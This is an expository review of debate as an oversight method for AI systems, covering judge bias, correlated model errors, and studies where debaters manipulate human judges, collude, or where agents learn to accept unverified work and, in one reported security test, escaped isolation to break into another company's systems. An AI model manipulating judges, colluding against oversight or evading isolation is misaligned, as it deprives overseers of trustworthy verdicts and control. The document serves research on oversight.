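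This objection applies to both of the newer methods, because both assume that the honest debater can answer every subclaim once the argument is in terms a person can judge. If it can't, a true answer may earn it no more than a false one, and it learns little from training on such questions. The objection is probably more serious than it looks in the theory. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems are likely to surpass people mainly through what they learn about the world, and less through raw computation. Most of the theorems assume that the advantage is raw computation.

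### Whether debaters can learn to be honest

Lechner and colleagues also point out that a winning honest strategy is useful only if the debaters can find it. In most of the theory they already know how the judge decides, but in this paper's model they have to learn it one verdict at a time, from a series of debates on new questions. The paper measures success by how many questions they answer wrongly along the way, although nobody tells them the right answers.

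In some cases constructed for the paper, two opposed debaters can never learn to answer correctly, while two who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating pair can choose arguments in order to learn about the judge from the verdict, including arguments that a debater trying to win would avoid. This is a drawback of rivalry, but it is hard to act on because an overseer who doesn't know the right answers can't reward debaters for making few mistakes. It is also unclear from these cases how often the problem would occur in real training.

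Wrong verdicts make learning much harder, even when the debaters cooperate. In ordinary machine learning of this kind, a few false labels cause roughly the same number of extra mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any d above 1, some debate problems take d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. If d is 10, each wrong verdict can lead to roughly ten mistakes.

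## When the judge can be swayed by something other than the truth

A debater earns its reward when the judge rules for it, whatever persuaded her. Suppose a debater can defend either of two answers, and its opponent takes the other. If the true answer would win 65% of debates before this judge, the debater should defend it. But if she has a strong hunch that the false answer is right, and the true answer would win only 45%, the debater wins more often by lying. Whether lies are harder to tell than to refute therefore depends as much on the judge as on the debaters.

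Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe what they want to hear. Their theorem about PSPACE suggests that above some threshold of judge quality, debate is limited mainly by the debaters' ability. They left open whether people are above that threshold.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A tired judge who misreads a sentence makes a random error. Another judge, or the same one tomorrow, might well read it correctly. If 25 judges each have a 70% chance of being right about a dispute, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Repeating the debate helps for the same reason.

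An error is systematic if judges tend to make it whenever the same kind of claim comes up. Suppose most people find a certain false claim about probability more convincing than its correction, so that each of the 25 judges has only a 40% chance of being right. The majority is then right about 15% of the time, and adding more judges makes a correct verdict even less likely.

Training debaters widens the difference between a judge's random errors and her systematic ones. Suppose a judge accepts one false claim in ten, and a liar can choose from 20 false claims to support its case. If her errors are random, the liar succeeds 10% of the time whichever claim it picks. If she always accepts the same false claims, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 is among them, and a debater that has learned which one can use it every time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026)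 applies this reasoning to safety research written by AI systems, where optimisation would leave mistakes mostly where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

Human judges in debate experiments have both missed honest arguments and been misled by dishonest ones. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people argued about a story that the judge could not read. In 38% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater that another judge might have caught. In 29%, the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition of the judge's. These percentages are rough because they seem to come from only about two dozen wrong verdicts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) attributes most of its judges' mistakes to the honest debater, which often chose poor quotations. Greater skill could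 fix that, but it would also help a dishonest debater find the judge's false intuitions.

### The detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a debater can gain by exploiting such weaknesses. The study used four detective stories with known solutions. In each, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. Each side spoke three times, and neither was allowed to invent facts.

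The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four known weaknesses in human judgement: the pull of first impressions, a preference for longer answers, respect for technical-sounding language, and a tendency to overlook bad logic. Half of the rewritten debates helped the side accusing the culprit and half helped its rival, which separates the effect of manipulation from the effect of being right. There were 68 debates in all, 64 rewritten and four original.

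Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the guilty suspect, with a 50-cent bonus for a right answer. Manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four kinds of manipulation ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, since only a fraction of participants saw each kind.

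The first speaker won 67% of the time when only its own speeches were manipulative, and 50% when only its opponent's were. The 8.6 points are half that gap. To see how this affects the debaters' incentives, suppose the honest side would win 60% of debates without manipulation, and manipulation adds 9 points to the win rate of whoever uses it. The table shows how often the honest side wins.

| | Liar argues plainly | Liar manipulates |
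|---|---|---|
| Honest side argues plainly | 60% | 51% |
| Honest side manipulates | 69% | 60% |

Each side does better by manipulating, whatever the other does, so a zero-sum reward pushes both towards it. An honest debater that refuses to manipulate while the liar does loses nearly all its advantage. If both manipulate, the judge is right as often as before only if manipulation helps true and false answers equally. It may not, since a judge's false intuition about the question helps only the liar. Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides manipulate.

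Before showing the debates to people, the researchers tested each rewritten debate on six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge shifted towards the manipulative side and none shifted away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore describe manipulation that had already worked on an AI judge, and unscreened attempts would probably have a smaller effect. But training would select much more heavily for tactics that work, and would do so using the same judge the debater has to persuade. The study can't show how often debaters would adopt such tactics unprompted, because the researchers told them to. Kenton and colleagues did, however, see models learn to exploit an AI judge during training.

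The participants judged these stories poorly even apart from the manipulation. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about half the time overall. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but each story kept the same order in every version, so the culprits may have looked guiltier in the two stories where their accusers went first. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites evidence of a bias towards the second speaker instead. If order does matter, this bias is one of the easier systematic errors to handle, because an overseer can run every debate in both orders.

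### Whether the opponent can expose the manipulation

A defender of debate can reply that exposing tricks is the opponent's job, and that a zero-sum reward gives it every reason to do so. The detective study doesn't test this reply, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. The opponent was therefore answering a plain version that the reader never saw. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can sway judgement even when the other side has a chance to respond, but the opponent in their debates had no chance to respond to the manipulation itself.

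Another of their results gives the reply some support. After the verdict, they asked participants whether either side had argued in a biased way. About 30% correctly named the manipulative side, and these participants had ruled for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. An opponent that pointed out the manipulation might help more judges notice it. But participants who had already rejected a side's case may have been quicker to call it biased. Discounting a manipulative speech could also lead a judge to the wrong verdict, since half of these speeches accused the real culprit.

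A liar can accuse an honest opponent of manipulation as easily as the opponent can accuse the liar, so an accusation helps the judge only if she can check it. If one side uses needless jargon, the other can restate the sentence in ordinary words, and she can see whether anything is missing. If one side's logic is bad, the other can use the same reasoning to reach an obviously absurd conclusion. It is much harder to show her that a first impression is still affecting her, because she would have to examine her own thinking.

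The opponent may do better to talk about the evidence than about its rival's style. Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues warn that this association doesn't prove that pointing judges towards physical evidence would help. More careful readers may have both noticed the evidence and been better at solving the case. Liu and colleagues also suggest giving judges a checklist that covers evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments, but have not tested one in debates.

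The opponent has an incentive to object only when doing so could affect the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict does not limit what else the arguments lead the judge to believe.

### Juries whose members make different mistakes

A judge's systematic errors are especially dangerous when the debaters narrow a dispute to a single claim. If the bookkeeper with the eight invoices knows that the judge misreads one supplier's handwriting, he will put the false figure on that supplier's invoice. Even if the auditor makes no mistakes and leads the judge to the false figure, the judge will misread it and rule for the bookkeeper.

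Voudouris, Witte and Akata make the general argument in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Diversity matters because a majority vote preserves any bias that most jurors share, however large the jury is.

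If each juror falls for a fixed 10% of false claims, independently of the other jurors, a majority falls for far fewer. The last two columns show the chance that a liar with 20 or 1,000 false claims to choose from can find at least one that fools the majority.

| Jurors | False claims that fool the majority | Liar has 20 claims | Liar has 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |
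| 3 | 2.8% | 43% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16% | over 99.9% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2% | 59% |

If all the jurors fall for the same claims, the first row applies regardless of the jury's size. Real juries would be somewhere in between, since many jurors would share the weaknesses in the detective study. AI judges may be no more independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds their errors so correlated that the best single judge beats the whole panel.

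The last column also shows why a jury's average accuracy is a poor guide to its safety. Nine independent jurors would fall for fewer than one false claim in a thousand, which would look excellent in an ordinary test, but a liar that can search through a thousand claims would still have a better than even chance of finding one that fools them. Voudouris and colleagues consider this worst case crucial. Experiments can't measure it when debaters are assigned the statements they defend, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* acknowledges this limit in its own jury tests.

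### Debates that tolerate some wrong answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a form of debate that stays safe even though the judge is sometimes wrong. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater argues that a statement is true and a challenger argues that it is false. The challenger may replace the human answers to some questions with any answers it likes, as long as those questions make up no more than ε of the total. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the first one can win only with an argument that would survive any set of human errors of that size.

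For example, suppose people could face a million questions, all equally common, and ε is 0.1%. The challenger can then overrule 1,000 answers. An argument that rests on 100 answers fails even if all of them are right, because the challenger can overrule every one. An argument that needs a majority of 5,000 answers, and has 4,000 in its favour, survives because at least 3,000 remain. As in prover-estimator debate, a fragile argument loses even when it is true. One objection in the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* is that this may rule out too much, because the challenger can use all 1,000 overrulings on the few questions that bear on the dispute.

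The challenger could also abuse the rule by deciding which answers to overrule only after seeing where the debate was going. To prevent this, Irving proposes a form of cross-examination in which a copy of the challenger, saved before the debate, decides which answers to overrule. The judge can ask the copy a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many answers. But the challenger then has to work out its objections in advance, which Irving thinks could be very hard.

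A more basic difficulty is that ε depends on which questions are counted. People may be right about 99.9% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters might bring them only strange questions from the other 0.1%. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then not guarantee a low error rate in debates. Irving points out that a developer can at least see which questions trained debaters bring to the judge. The developer could therefore measure how often people get those wrong, if it had a more reliable way to answer them.

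In the comments, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could establish ε when nobody knows the right answers. Irving replied that for some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time could supply more accurate answers for comparison. Otherwise, he suggested, a developer could raise ε until debate stopped producing useful work, then lower it a little. He conceded that this option wasn't amazing. It limits protection against judges' errors to what is possible while debate remains useful, which may not be enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, still lists systematic human error as an open problem.

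In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered a more modest goal. If people judge some kinds of question better than others, it may be enough to know which kinds they judge badly and not rely on debate for those. They suggested looking for them by comparing people's verdicts with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote, or with independent tests. A majority vote would miss errors that most people share, so finding those would depend on the independent tests.

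## When both advisers assert the same falsehood

Listeners in the mathematics experiment could usually trust an answer that both advisers gave, because the two rarely lied at the same time. A judge has less reason to trust two AI debaters that agree. They may have lied independently, or each may have picked the answer that was more likely to win. They may also share a mistake or be cooperating against the judge.

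### What an agreed answer is worth

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. Adviser 1 tells the truth with probability c and adviser 2 with probability t, and they report independently. They agree on the right answer with probability ct and on the wrong one with probability (1 − c)(1 − t). An agreed answer is therefore right with probability

ct / (ct + (1 − c)(1 − t))

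This exceeds one half only if c + t exceeds 1. The table works it out for two pairs of advisers.

| Adviser 1 tells the truth | Adviser 2 tells the truth | Agreed answer is right | Adviser 1 is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 83% | 99% |
| 70% | 20% | 37% | 90% |

A judge who heard only the first of these advisers would be 95% sure of his answer. She should become less sure if a habitual liar agrees with him, and more sure if the liar contradicts him. With the second pair, she should reject any answer that both advisers give.

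The formula treats the advisers alike, so she can apply it to an agreed answer without knowing which of them is the liar. She needs to know this only if they disagree.

A longer list of possible answers makes agreement more informative, because two liars would have to choose the same falsehood. If there are nine wrong answers and liars choose among them at random, an agreed answer from the second pair is right 84% of the time instead of 37%. But this helps only if the liars' choices are spread across the wrong answers, and two debaters who want to win may favor the same one.

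### Choosing the answer that will win

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models debaters who know the truth and choose which answer to defend. In the version with two debaters and two possible answers, the first debater states an answer, and the second hears it before stating its own. If they agree, the judge has to accept their answer and picks the winner at random. If they disagree, each presents evidence for its answer over a fixed number of rounds, and the judge then chooses the answer she finds more likely.

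Both debaters can always find some evidence, but evidence for the true answer is slightly stronger or weaker than evidence for the false one. The judge takes the evidence at face value, without considering why a debater chose it. In a long enough debate, the small difference in strength outweighs whatever she believed at the start. If she begins by thinking the false answer four times as likely as the true one, and each round raises the odds of the true answer by about 10.5%, she will think the true answer more likely after fourteen rounds.

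The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Each debater also gains or loses 0.1 when the judge is right, so the game is not strictly zero-sum. The table shows the payoffs in two cases, with the first debater's payoff listed first. In the left-hand case, the truth is easier to support and each debater loses the extra 0.1. In the right-hand case, the falsehood is easier to support and each debater gains it.

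| First debater | Second debater | Truth easier, debaters prefer her wrong | Falsehood easier, debaters prefer her right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | True answer | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| True answer | False answer | 0.9, −0.1 | 0, 1 |
| False answer | True answer | −0.1, 0.9 | 1, 0 |
| False answer | False answer | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Backward induction starts with the last choice, which here is the second debater's. When the truth is easier to support and the first debater has told it, the second gets 0.4 by agreeing and −0.1 by disagreeing. If the first has lied, the second gets 0.9 by contradicting the lie and 0.5 by agreeing with it. The second therefore tells the truth either way. The first can foresee this and expects 0.4 from the truth and −0.1 from a lie, so it tells the truth too, although both debaters would prefer the judge to be wrong.

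When the falsehood is easier to support, the second debater gets 1 by contradicting a truthful first debater and only 0.6 by agreeing. If the first debater lies, the second gets 0.5 by agreeing and 0 by objecting. The second therefore states the falsehood either way, and the first states it too. Both would have been better off if they had both told the truth, and both wanted the judge to be right. Because they agree, no debate takes place, and the judge hears no argument against the false answer.

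With two debaters, the outcome depends on which answer is easier to support, as Irving and colleagues' claim about lies and refutations would suggest. An odd number of debaters reverses both results. If three debaters split two against one, the majority presents twice as much evidence, and a small difference in quality can't make up for that. All three therefore state the truth if they slightly prefer the judge to be right, and the falsehood if they slightly prefer her to be wrong, regardless of which answer is easier to support.

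The result for odd numbers of debaters looks fragile. It requires a judge who counts three versions of much the same case as three separate pieces of evidence, and debaters who answer in turn. If three debaters answered at the same time, all telling the truth and all lying would both be equilibria, because a lone dissenter would lose either way. The result for two debaters is more robust, since each does better with the easier answer whatever the other says. But the model still assumes that both debaters know the truth and which answer is easier to support, and that they reason without error. It also gives the judge no way to reject an answer they agree on.

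### Sharing the same mistakes

Honest advisers can also agree on a falsehood. Suppose two advisers are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so an agreed answer is right about 99% of the time. If they make identical errors, they always agree, so an agreed answer is right only 90% of the time and the second adviser adds no information.

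Language models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

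*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation, if two advisers were each right 90% of the time, an answer they agreed on would have a 6.6% chance of being false, compared with 1.2% for independent advisers.

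Adding more models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their answers matched the majority of 100 human readers on 90.9% of these, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A small comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) suggests that a judge cannot screen out shared mistakes by asking the models how sure they are. GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in the 12 wrong answers they shared.

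All these experiments measure models that answer questions or judge responses, not debaters. A debater rewarded for finding flaws might notice a mistake it would otherwise have made itself. Often, at least one model also has the right answer and could object. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. Voting discards a correct answer that only one model gives. A debate could in principle rescue that answer, if the model takes part and can give the judge a reason she can check.

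A model debating a copy of itself is unlikely to provide a dissenter, since both copies start with the same beliefs. Irving and colleagues proposed this setup to keep the debaters equally strong, but it also maximizes the overlap in their mistakes.

### When rivals have something to share

In a strictly zero-sum contest, two advisers have no reason to cooperate, because any deal that helps one hurts the other. The same is true of a repeated contest if their total payoffs over all the rounds are exactly opposed.

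A well-meant change to the rewards can create such outcomes. Suppose the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if the judge finds the debate inconclusive. A debater with an even chance of winning notices a flaw in its opponent's argument. If it points out the flaw, the judge has a 20% chance of getting confused and giving up, and otherwise the debater wins 60% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 if it objects and 0.5 if it stays silent, so it stays silent. If an inconclusive debate gave each side 0.5, the expected reward for objecting would rise to 0.58, and the debater would object.

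Kovařík and Carey describe the resulting incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea for a similar reason. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could collect the reward by telling lies that are consistent with each other.

Sornwanee's payoffs also allow a deal between the debaters. When the truth is easier to support and each debater prefers the judge to be wrong, each gets 0.4 if both tell the truth and 0.5 if both lie. The deal fails in a single debate because either debater can get 0.9 by breaking it. Suppose instead that the same two debaters meet repeatedly, answer at the same time, and go back to telling the truth for good once either breaks the deal. A debater who breaks it gains 0.4 at once but loses 0.1 in every later debate, so they can keep lying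 together if, after each debate, there is at least an 80% chance of another.

Even when a contest has one winner and one loser, both sides can gain from a trade if winning matters more to one than to the other. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn’t Everything*, studied about 32,000 sumo bouts. Each wrestler has 15 bouts in a tournament. An eighth win lifts a wrestler about 11 places in the rankings, while any other win is worth about three, and each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year. On the last day, a wrestler with seven wins therefore gains much more by winning than an opponent who already has eight loses by losing.

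Such wrestlers won about 25 percentage points more often than expected on the last day. If rigging explains the whole excess, about half of these bouts were fixed. Extra effort could explain the high win rate, but not why the opponent did unusually well the next time the two met, as if the favour were being returned. The excess wins disappeared when the press was investigating match-fixing, and were fewer in the last year of a wrestler's career, when he had less time left to return a favour. A developer who kept only the debaters that won more than half their debates would create the same kind of threshold.

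Debaters may also have aims outside the contest, in which case their overall interests are not zero-sum even though the rules of the debate are. Suppose the winner gains 1 point and the loser loses 1, but each debater also gains 3 if the judge accepts a plan that would give AI systems more computing power. If one debater proposes the plan, the other gains 1 by exposing a fatal flaw in it. If the other stays silent, it loses 1 for losing the debate but gains 3 from the plan, which leaves it with a net gain of 2.

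### Collusion without a deal

AI agents can drift into covering for each other without making any deal. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two agents each complete a task and then check the other's work, for ten rounds. An agent may accept the other's work only after reading the full log of how it was done. But the logs are too long to send, so the rules require both agents to reject everything. Both earn points whenever either verdict matches the actual quality of the work, and the work was correct 87% of the time. An agent that follows the rule therefore learns after most rounds that its verdict was wrong.

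Luo and colleagues report that agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models. The agents never began by accepting each other's work unread. After a few rounds, one wrote itself a note that it shouldn't automatically reject work when the log was missing, and then began accepting it. The agents share points in this game, so neither gains by exposing the other. The finding is therefore better evidence about what happens without rivalry than about debate, and it supports keeping the rewards opposed.

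Agents can also find ways to communicate that their developers did not intend. Luo and colleagues describe an OpenAI security test in July 2026 in which agents that were supposed to be isolated used a software repository as a message board. The agents then worked together to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Making it pay to object

A direct remedy is to reward a debater extra for exposing a false answer. In the repeated version of Sornwanee's game, a bonus of 0.5 for breaking the deal would raise the chance of another debate needed to sustain the deal from 80% to 90%. Competition authorities use the same principle when they offer leniency to the first member of a cartel to confess, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) includes leniency and whistleblowing among the human methods that developers could adapt. The bonus has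 to depend on the objection being right, since otherwise debaters would earn it by inventing flaws. The remedy is therefore still limited by what the judge can check.

Luo and colleagues avoided that problem by making the reward depend on evidence. In training, an agent that had not received the log got 0 for rejecting the work and −1 for accepting it, whether or not the work was correct. With the log, it got 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted unverified work fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable loss in how well they did their own tasks. Simply punishing mistaken approvals instead would have required an extra penalty more than 11 times the reward for a correct verdict, and the penalty would have to grow as the agents became more reliable. The method works here because a program can check whether a log has arrived, which is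 easier than checking whether a debater has really looked for the flaw in an argument.

Penalising disagreement is likely to make matters worse. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, note that two agents could avoid such a penalty by always choosing the same action, whatever the facts. They instead propose a reward that uses the gap between the agents' choices to infer and cancel their biases, but the designer has to know in advance how the two biases are related.

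They also propose scoring each agent by how well its report predicts the other's. In their example, two agents each receive a private signal. Both signals are high in one state of the world, and exactly one is low in the other state. Multiplied by nine, the scores are:

| An agent reports | If the other reports high | If the other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 1 |
| Low | 9 | −9 |

If one agent is truthful, the other does best by being truthful too. But the example has another equilibrium, in which agent 1 always reports high and agent 2 always reports low. Neither gains by switching, since agent 1's payoff would fall from 1 to −9 and agent 2's from 9 to 7. The designer learns nothing from these reports, so the scheme needs a way to steer the agents towards the truthful equilibrium.

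Giving the debaters different roles ensures that one of them argues against the answer. The critic in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues gains nothing by agreeing. Neither side sees the other's private reasoning, which also makes it harder for them to coordinate. But both sides are copies of one model. If that model aimed to maximize their combined reward, which is fixed, it would have no reason to prefer either side winning, and any other aim could then determine what it argued. Assigned roles also don't help if the falsehood is easier to support, because the judge would hear the case for the truth and still reject it.

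Choosing models from different companies may not be enough to reduce the mistakes they share. Among the six leading commercial models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average error correlation was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for three models from Google. Between these models and smaller ones that anyone can download, it was only 0.07. But the smaller models were right only about two thirds of the time, compared with about nine times in ten for the leading ones. If a developer paired a leading model with a smaller one, the smaller model would be less likely to share its opponent's mistakes but might be too weak to refute them.

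## Experiments in which AI systems debate before a judge

In most tests of debate between AI systems, researchers use released models without training them further. They prompt each model to argue for an assigned position and show the exchange to a judge. The models gain nothing by winning and compete only because the prompt tells them to. Such tests can show whether a judge learns something from two opposed arguments, but not what advisers would learn to say if they were rewarded when the judge made mistakes.

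The early results depended largely on what the judge could see. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer hard questions about a long text. In 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported a gain when human debaters could read a text hidden from the judge and show her short quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also reported a gain in this setup, with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single consultant and 60% unaided. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. Kenton and colleagues then tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, and debate beat consultancy on all of them. But on text questions with no hidden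 source, debate helped one of their four judge models, made no clear difference to another, and left two less accurate than when they answered alone.

### Why a hidden text with quotations favours the honest side

In the 2024 experiment with AI debaters, software compared every quotation with the story and marked the exact matches, and the judge was told to trust only those. A debater could choose which passages to show but couldn't get an invented one marked, so a marked quotation was what economists call verifiable evidence. Both debaters also had the whole story, so if one quoted a misleading passage, the other could quote the passage that corrected it.

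A consultant has no opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 52% of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the human consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A more skilled consultant would probably obscure it better.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also tested how much the quotations mattered by letting debaters present only quotations, only arguments in their own words, or both. AI judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the debater with the wrong answer more than the one with the right answer. The main experiment still used both because the combination was more natural to read. The paper also warns that without verified quotations, a debater could make up a story in which its answer was right.

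The quotations only partly match unforgeable evidence. AI judges sometimes accepted quotations that the software had not marked as genuine, although they were instructed not to. A model's knowledge may also include things that no document states, and it cannot support those with a quotation.

To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had a model write several drafts of each speech and used the one that a second model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. Verified quotations may also explain the improvement in debates, because a better advocate for the truth can find better passages, while a better liar is still limited to what the story contains. Kenton and colleagues compared weaker and stronger debaters on a wider range of questions and found the same tendency in debate, but it was much smaller.

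### People judging matters they know little about

Newer experiments drop the hidden text and rely instead on a difference in knowledge between the debaters and the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had 507 people judge statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, on each. In one pair about supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that US policy in the 1970s constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it only supported exploratory research. The false statement fits the belief that supersonic aircraft never existed, and about half the participants began with a mistaken general view of this kind.

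Each participant picked a statement, read an exchange, and picked again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Each person judged only one debate, so what they learned from it could not affect their judgment of another. Participants in two other groups read a debate alone and then discussed it, either with other people or with two AI models. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose the true statement before and after reading, with both choices made before any discussion.

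| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, later discussed with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The gain in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it probably overstates the effect of debate. Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. The first score is well below the 50% expected from guessing. If everyone had forgotten the debate and guessed again, about 46 would have been right, which would have produced about half the improvement. Guessing would also give at least 53 right answers about 9% of the time.

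Combining the three debate groups gives a better estimate. The percentages imply that the share of right answers among these 324 people rose from about 48% to 59%. Coin tosses would do that well only about once in a thousand tries. The debates therefore helped, but readers were still wrong in about four cases out of ten. The advantage over consultancy is less certain because only about 80 people read a consultant.

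Panels did somewhat better than individuals. The researchers combined people's answers into group verdicts after the fact, giving more weight to more confident votes, and these verdicts were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. The accuracy after the debate is about what one would expect from averaging out individual mistakes, since a majority of three independent people who are each right 61% of the time is right about 66% of the time. Weighting by confidence makes sense because people who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time. Accuracy didn't improve when people discussed the debate with one another, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

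### Judges who already hold a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), the judges were 68 people in the United States, half of whom already held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. They judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. A general view is not enough to settle such claims, since someone who rightly believes that masks help may still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

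GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and had sources to cite. The judges could ask questions. The experiment produced 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each with three rounds.

| Judges' views | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

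Debate helped judges with mainstream views and sceptical judges equally, by seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges, as Rahman and colleagues report, because consultancy made them worse and sceptical judges better. That difference may be chance, since the test of whether the two groups responded differently gave p = 0.13.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more trustworthy, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard only one adviser. After consultancies, they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

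### How hard a test consultancy is

These results look less impressive given that, in consultancy, the experimenters gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend about half the time. Based on figures from Rahman and colleagues, judges were right in about 84% of the sessions in which the consultant defended the truth and 37% of those in which it defended a falsehood. Averaging the two equally gives roughly 60%.

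A consultant that could choose its own answer would normally be right more than half the time. If it were right more than about 70% of the time, and judges reacted to it in the same way, the judges would do better with the consultant than they did with debate. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably easy to beat for this reason.

In an open version of consultancy, the consultant defended the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right on 84% of the text questions without a hidden source. The judges were about as likely to follow the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In the corresponding version of debate, one model defended the answer it would have given and a second argued against it. The judges then rejected many more of the first model's wrong answers, but also some more of its right ones.

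Overall accuracy with debate was about the same for the strongest judge and lower for the weaker ones. Whether debate is worth using then depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A developer who uses the verdicts to train a model may care most about wrong answers that the judge approves, because the model will learn to repeat them. Someone who only wants the best available answer may do better to trust a consultant that is usually right.

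### AI judges that already know the answer

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also put the debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 before AI judges. The table shows some of the results when the researchers did not tell the judges to adopt a view.

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
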